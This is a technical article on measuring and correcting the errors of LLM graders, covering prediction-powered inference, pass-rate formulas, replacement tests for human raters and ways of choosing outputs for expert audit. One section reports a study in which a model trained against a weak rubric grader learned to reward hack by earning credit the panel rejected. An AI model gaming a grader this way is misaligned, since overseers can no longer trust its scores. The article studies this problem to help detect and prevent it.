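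The marking schemes needed more work than the scoring rule. MathArena's team had Gemini draft the schemes using Ma and colleagues' method, then rewrote large parts of most of them by hand. Some drafts were so rigid that they excluded small variations on a valid approach. The team later concluded that it had still underestimated how much the schemes mattered, because small wording problems often misled the graders and caused much of the disagreement with the human scores.

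People reviewed every solution before MathArena published the results, using the three grading models' explanations to work faster. Solutions to the two geometry problems contained pages of algebra that would have taken too long to check, so the reviewers assumed that the models had together found every relevant error. They concentrated on whether the same error received the same deduction in each proof. If all three models missed an error, the final score would therefore not have reflected it.

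## Correcting grader scores and choosing what experts should check

MathArena's reviewers could check every solution because there was only one olympiad to check. A developer with thousands of outputs can instead have experts rate a random sample, measure the LLM grader's average error on that sample, and subtract that error from the grader's average score on the rest.

### Subtracting the average error

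Suppose the invented grader, which scored 100 outputs 0.35 points too high on average, scores another 1,000 outputs from the same source. Its average score for these outputs, which no expert rates, is 3.60. The corrected average is 3.60 − 0.35 = 3.25.

This is the simplest case of *prediction-powered inference*, a way of combining a few trusted measurements with many machine predictions. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give this formula for an average:

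corrected average = grader's average on the new outputs − average of (*g* − *e*) on the expert-rated outputs

95% margin of error = 1.96 × √(variance of (*g* − *e*) / *n* + variance of *g* / *N*)

Here *g* is the grader's score, *e* is the expert's, *n* is the number of expert-rated outputs and *N* is the number of new ones. In the example, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.5675 / 100 + 1.41 / 1,000), or about ±0.16. The 100 expert ratings alone would give 3.15 ± 0.23. Without the grader, experts would have to rate about 200 outputs to reach ±0.16, so the 1,000 machine scores narrow the margin as much as about 100 extra expert ratings would.

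Grading more outputs would narrow the margin only slightly. Even with an unlimited number, it would be ±0.15, because the uncertainty in the 0.35 would remain. Another 100 expert ratings would reduce the margin to ±0.13.

A poor grader widens the interval but doesn't make it wrong. The interval can even be wider than the one from expert ratings alone. If every output from some source deserved a 3 or a 4, in the same proportions as in the example, the expert scores would have a variance of 0.25 and the grader's errors a variance of 0.53. With 100 ratings, the interval would be ±0.10 using the expert ratings alone and at least ±0.14 using the corrected average.

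*PPI++* (2023) addresses this with a weight, λ, that controls how much the grader counts:

corrected average = experts' average on the sample + λ × (grader's average on the new outputs − grader's average on the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the first formula, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the grader's scores. The best λ for the 1,000 outputs is about 0.73, which gives an estimate of 3.22 ± 0.15. According to *PPI++*, choosing λ this way is essentially never worse than using 0 or 1.

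These corrections apply to averages, not to single outputs. Taking 0.35 off every score would introduce errors into the 52 scores that were exactly right. The method in *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) comes closer to correcting individual verdicts by learning separate corrections for different groups of outputs. It raised accuracy by about 4.6 percentage points on average.

### When the outputs change

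The formula requires the expert-rated outputs and the new ones to come from the same source. Suppose the new outputs all deserve a 2 or a 3, with 2s and 3s in the same proportion as before. The grader's bias on such outputs is +0.62, so its average is 3.22 when the experts' would be 2.60. Subtracting 0.35 gives 2.87, with an interval of 2.71 to 3.03, which excludes the experts' average.

The same can happen when the task changes, when a company updates the grader, or when a new model answers the same questions. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) calls this last case a transport failure. The prompts are identical, but the new model writes in a different style and the grader's bias depends on style. The remedy is to have experts rate some of the new model's outputs and test whether the average error left after correction is zero. With only 30 ratings, the margin in the example would be about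 ±0.29, so the check could easily miss the 0.27-point mistake above.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also require the grader to be independent of the expert-rated sample. If a team rewrites its prompt until the grader does well on the 100 outputs, the grader's error on those outputs will understate its error on other outputs.

For pass-or-fail verdicts, there is a correction that allows for a change in the share of good outputs. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a formula from medical testing:

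true pass rate = (grader's pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Sensitivity* is the share of good outputs that the grader passes, and *specificity* is the share of bad outputs that it fails. With a pass mark of 4, the invented grader has a sensitivity of 92.5% and a specificity of 66.7%. It passes 57 of the 100 outputs while the expert passes 40, a difference of 17 points. On a harder set where only 10% of outputs are good, the grader would pass about 39%. Subtracting the same 17 points gives 22%, while the formula gives the correct 10%.

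However, the formula is accurate only if the grader's two rates stay the same on new outputs. The invented grader passes 17 of the 30 outputs that deserve a 3, but only 3 of the 30 that deserve a 1 or a 2. If most of the failing outputs in a new set deserve a 3, the grader's specificity drops and the formula overestimates the pass rate.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how much this can damage a comparison of two models. The formula's denominator, Youden's *J*, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to quality. Dividing by a low *J* magnifies any mistake in the two rates, by a factor of five when *J* is 0.2.

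Fiedler measured *J* for two graders on multiple-choice questions, using answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

| Subject | Grader | *J* on Gemma's answers | *J* on Qwen's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, both graders could barely separate Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, though they did better with Qwen's. A shared model family can't fully explain this, since Mistral's grader had the same trouble. When Fiedler used the grader's error rates on one model to correct both models' biology results, one comparison favoured the wrong model with high confidence. A team comparing models therefore needs expert ratings for each one, at least until it has shown that the grader's error rates are about the same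 for all of them.

### Fourteen graders that accept almost everything

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tried several corrections on a hard grading task. Fourteen language models wrote feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students, then judged every piece of feedback valid or invalid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models. Labelling the feedback from five of them took about 200 hours, and the sixth set came from earlier work. About 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, for example because it suggested a wrong fix or referred to code that wasn't in the program.

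Most of the graders accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected under 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the largest share of invalid feedback (53.5%) but accepted the smallest share of valid feedback (83.8%). Overall accuracy still looked good because so little of the feedback was invalid.

The goal was to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid. The table gives the error in that estimate.

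| Method | Error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Worst single grader | 17.6 |
| Majority vote of 14 | 14.8 |
| Majority vote after repairing the data | 4.8 |
| Minority veto after repairing the data | 2.8 |
| Regression with five labelled models | 1.2 |

Each figure except the last is the largest error among the six labelled models. Surprisingly, the worst single error was too strict. Estimates for Qwen Coder Plus ranged from 75.2% to 97.6%, and the human figure was 92.8%.

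The majority vote did badly at first because 9.7% of the verdicts were missing and each missing verdict counted against the feedback. Most were missing because a grader's reply didn't follow the required format. Jain and colleagues recovered many of them by matching misquoted feedback to the original, which left 3.5% missing.

Under the *minority veto*, feedback counts as invalid if at least 4 of the 14 graders reject it. This makes sense when graders rarely reject anything, and missing verdicts hardly affect it. The veto's error is only 2.8 points, but it rejects just 30.9% of the invalid feedback, compared with 19.2% for the majority vote. It also rejects 4.5% of the valid feedback. When 7.5% of the feedback is invalid, the veto wrongly accepts about 5 items in 100 and wrongly rejects about 4, so the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. If half the feedback were invalid, the same veto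 would put the valid share at 82% instead of 50%.

The *regression* estimates each grader's error rates and uses them to work out how much feedback is really valid. For every pair of a writer and a grader, the model is

share accepted = share valid × rate of accepting valid feedback + share invalid × rate of accepting invalid feedback

With 14 writers and 14 graders, there are 196 observed acceptance shares and 42 unknowns (one valid share per writer and two rates per grader). The method searches for the values that best fit the observed shares, with a penalty for departing from the human-labelled results. Without human labels, it was off by up to 15.8 points, because many combinations of lenient graders and poor feedback fit the data equally well. Human labels for one model were enough for it to match the veto.

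The comparison between 1.2 and 2.8 points makes the regression look better than it is. With five of the six models labelled, only one is left for testing, so 1.2 is the average of six tests, not the worst of them. The models were also much alike, with five of the six between 92.8% and 95.4%. Guessing that each model matches the average of the other five, without using a grader, would be off by 2.3 points on average. The regression roughly halves that error, which is useful but less impressive than the drop from 17.6. It also depends on each grader's error rates being the same for every writer, and Fiedler's biology results show that they can differ widely.

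### Modelling the grader's bias

Besides a grader's average error, a team may want to measure other effects, such as a bias towards one model's outputs. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a regression framework from the UK AI Security Institute that estimates several such effects together.

The framework treats each score as a reading from a hidden continuous scale, which cut-points divide into the visible scores. The steps between scores can therefore have different sizes. The simplest version is

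log-odds of a score of *j* or less = *c*ⱼ − (*β*₀ + *β*₁ × grader + *β*₂ × model)

The cut-point *c*ⱼ separates score *j* from the next one up. "Grader" is +1 for the LLM grader and −1 for the human, so the gap between them on the hidden scale is 2*β*₁. "Model" is coded +1 and −1 in the same way for the two models that wrote the outputs. Researchers can add terms for particular questions, the length of the answer, or a particular grader scoring a particular model's outputs. With several graders of each kind, they can estimate the average difference between LLM and human graders and how much individual graders vary within each group.

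The output is a range of credible values for each effect. Dubois and colleagues suggest treating a grader as practically equivalent to the human if the whole range for the gap lies between −0.18 and +0.18. A shift of 0.18 would raise a pass rate of 40% to about 44%. The invented grader raises it to 57%, a shift of about 0.7.

The model can also separate bias from noise. In one demonstration, agreement among the graders was below zero. It rose substantially after Dubois and colleagues removed each grader's average leniency from the predictions, so most of the disagreement came from some graders consistently scoring higher than others. All their examples use simulated data, so they show how the method works but not how biased real graders are.

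The basic version assumes that a grader shifts scores by the same amount at every level of quality, but the invented grader scores 2s and 3s too high and 5s slightly too low. Equivalence on this measure is also weak grounds for replacing experts. Randomly reassigning an expert's scores to different outputs would give an estimated gap of zero, because the overall distribution wouldn't change. The result supports using the grader for averages, provided that a separate check shows that it also ranks outputs sensibly.

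### Tests for replacing an expert

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes a direct test of whether a model can replace a human rater. The test needs at least three people who have rated the same 50 to 100 outputs.

The test leaves out one person at a time. For each output, it compares the LLM's score and the left-out person's score with the scores of the remaining people. The LLM gets a win if it is at least as close to them as the left-out person is, and the person gets a win if the reverse holds, so a tie counts for both. The LLM beats that person if

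person's share of wins − LLM's share of wins < *ε*

and the difference is statistically reliable after a correction for testing several people. The LLM passes if it beats at least half of them, which means two out of three in the smallest case.

The allowance *ε* reflects the higher cost of human ratings. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.1 for online workers. Three of their ten data sets had expert raters. Experts compared chatbot conversations in one, rated summaries in another, and rated emotional support for LGBTQ youth in the third. With plain prompts, none of six models from 2024 passed on the first two data sets, and two passed on the third. With four scored examples added to the prompt, two models passed on the summaries.

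An allowance of 0.2 is generous for technical work. Suppose three experts always agree and fail 10 of 100 outputs, while an LLM grader passes all 100. The experts' share of wins is 100% and the grader's is 90%, a difference of 0.10. This is well within the allowance, so the grader passes the test despite a false-pass rate of 100%. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version of the test for data in which one label is much more common than the others, and anyone who grades mostly good outputs should use it.

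Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, published a successor in November 2026 that doesn't need the same people to rate every output. It draws three human ratings for each output, replaces one of them with the LLM's, and compares the agreement within the two sets of three, using Krippendorff's alpha. It repeats this on many random resamples of the outputs. The LLM passes if agreement reliably falls by less than

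0.1 × (1 − agreement among the humans)

When human agreement is 0.60, for example, the replacement may lower agreement by at most 0.04. In one set of news summaries with that level of human agreement, Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.65 and Llama 3.1 8B lowered it to 0.28. The grader that passes everything would fail this test, because no drop in agreement is allowed when experts agree perfectly.

Omar and colleagues ran the test on 20 data sets with 18 models, including GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models passed in 35% of the combinations with a standard prompt, and in 47% when each could use its best prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 sets with at least one prompt. About 100 items were usually enough. One set consisted of photographs with known correct labels, which let the researchers check the test itself. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least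 as accurate as the people, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

None of the 20 sets involved grading proofs or code, so a team in a technical field would have to run the test on its own outputs. The team also shouldn't use the test where people hardly agree. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues recommend agreement of at least 0.2.

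Passing either test supports using the LLM in place of one more rater from the same group, on the same kind of output. It doesn't show that the group was right or support using the LLM to grade a new model's outputs.

### Top-graded outputs collect over-credit

Teams often use a grader to pick outputs rather than to estimate an average. The invented grader's error looks different when the outputs are sorted by its scores instead of the expert's.

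| Grader's score | Outputs | Expert's average | Over-credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.22 | −0.22 |
| 2 | 10 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 3 | 24 | 2.67 | +0.33 |
| 4 | 36 | 3.53 | +0.47 |
| 5 | 21 | 4.43 | +0.57 |

The grader gave 21 outputs a 5, but the expert gave only 12 of them a 5 and rated the 21 at 4.43 on average. An output can get a top grade because it is excellent or because the grader overrated it, so overrated outputs are more common among those with top grades than in the full set. This happens even when the grader has no overall bias.

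Selecting outputs by the grader's scores still works here. The chosen outputs are 1.28 points better than average by the expert's scores, compared with 1.50 by the grader's. ProofGrader's choices among 16 proofs were similarly close to the best available. Grader errors are a bigger problem when a model can learn what they are and produce more outputs that trigger them.

### Training against a rubric grader

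In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts, a grader scores them, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the high-scoring ones. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on medical and science questions. Each question had its own list of yes-or-no criteria. One set of runs used GPT-4o-mini as the grader and another used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B.

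GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 served as a reference panel that was not used in training. The panel's members agreed with human graders about as well as humans agree with each other on similar tests, although the panel isn't a group of experts. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of each.

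Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated the share of the training grader's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected.

| Training grader | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

When GPT-4o-mini was the grader, the model's training score kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. By the end, about two-thirds of the apparent new progress in medicine came from GPT-4o-mini giving too much credit. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end. Larger versions of the trained model, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern when trained with GPT-4o-mini.

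The wrong credits fell into three groups of similar size. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some. In 35%, the grader credited something the answer never stated. In 29%, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the required point. GPT-OSS-120B, a better grader, made about a seventh as many of these mistakes, in nearly the same proportions.

A better grader also can't fix an incomplete rubric. Strong judges preferred the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the original when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original when they judged overall quality without them. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Most of the criteria rewarded an answer for mentioning something, and few would have lowered its score for adding a false claim.

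Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely the model was to produce those answers without the rubric. This gap shrank as long as the model was really improving. Within each run, it followed the panel's score closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's peak. A team could stop training at that point without paying for a panel.

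Other work tries to prevent the problem. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so the training target keeps changing. It measures success with a stronger LLM grader from a different family, which would miss any error that both graders make. Having experts rate the model's outputs at several points during training would catch such errors.

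### Which outputs to send to experts

A team with limited expert hours has to choose which outputs experts will check. A common rule is to run the grader several times on each output and send the output to an expert when the scores differ.

Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, tested this on students' short science answers. Qwen 2.5 72B graded each answer ten times, and the answer went to a person unless enough runs agreed. They raised the required share from 55% to 95%, at which point all ten runs had to agree.

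| Labels | Answers kept by the grader | Accuracy on those |
|---|---|---|
| Two (correct or incorrect) | 98.2%, falling to 85.6% | 77.4%, rising to 81.1% |
| Five (such as partially correct or irrelevant) | 92.8%, falling to 54.0% | 59.3%, rising to 64.1% |

With two labels, the stricter rule sent a further 13% of the answers to experts and removed 27% of the errors, about twice as many as choosing answers at random would have removed. With five labels, it sent 42% of the answers to experts and removed 49% of the errors, barely more than random choice would have. Even where all ten runs agreed, the grader was wrong on 36% of the answers.

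Repeated runs reveal only errors that vary between runs, and most of o3's error in Ma and colleagues' five-run test did not vary. A grader that misses a false lemma can give the proof a 7 every time, and the agreement makes the score look reliable.

Using different models helps only if they make different mistakes. In Jain and colleagues' study, more than a quarter of the invalid feedback was missed by all 14 graders. If each had independently missed 80% of it, all 14 would have missed the same item only about 4% of the time.

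Rules based on the score itself don't need repeated runs. The table applies several to the 100-output example with a pass mark of 4.

| Outputs sent to experts | Number | Wrong passes found (of 20) | Wrong fails found (of 3) | Inexact scores found (of 48) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 36 | about 7 | about 1 | about 17 |
| Graded 4, just above the pass mark | 36 | 17 | 0 | 20 |
| Graded 3 or 4, either side of it | 60 | 17 | 3 | 33 |
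| Graded 2 or 3, the lower middle | 34 | 0 | 3 | 17 |

Having experts check outputs that score just above the pass mark would cut the false-pass rate from 33% to 5%. The three remaining false passes have a grade of 5, so no rule about borderline scores would find them. For finding inexact scores in general, checking outputs just above the pass mark is only slightly better than choosing outputs at random.

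Sending outputs with mid-range grader scores to experts can miss many errors when the grader is generous. Graders make the most errors on half-right work, and a generous grader scores much of that work above the middle of the scale. In the example, 33 of the 48 inexact scores are on outputs that the expert rated 2 or 3, and the grader gave 20 of those outputs a 4 or a 5. Checking the outputs that the grader scored 2 or 3 finds no more errors there than checking a random sample of the same size. This rule should work better with a grader that gives half-right work mid-range scores, and a team can check whether its grader does so in its own table of expert and grader scores.

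Of these rules, random auditing is the least efficient at finding a particular error, but it is the only one that can find every kind of error, including confident errors that all the graders share. If experts check 100 randomly chosen passes and find nothing wrong, up to about 3% of all passes could still be wrong, and a larger audit would lower that limit.

The correction formulas also require a random sample. If experts rated only the outputs graded 4, they would measure a bias of +0.47 instead of +0.35. A team can combine targeted checks with random ones if it records each output's chance of selection and weights the ratings accordingly. For example, if experts rate every output graded 4 and a random fifth of the other outputs, the team should count each rating in the second group five times when it calculates the average error.
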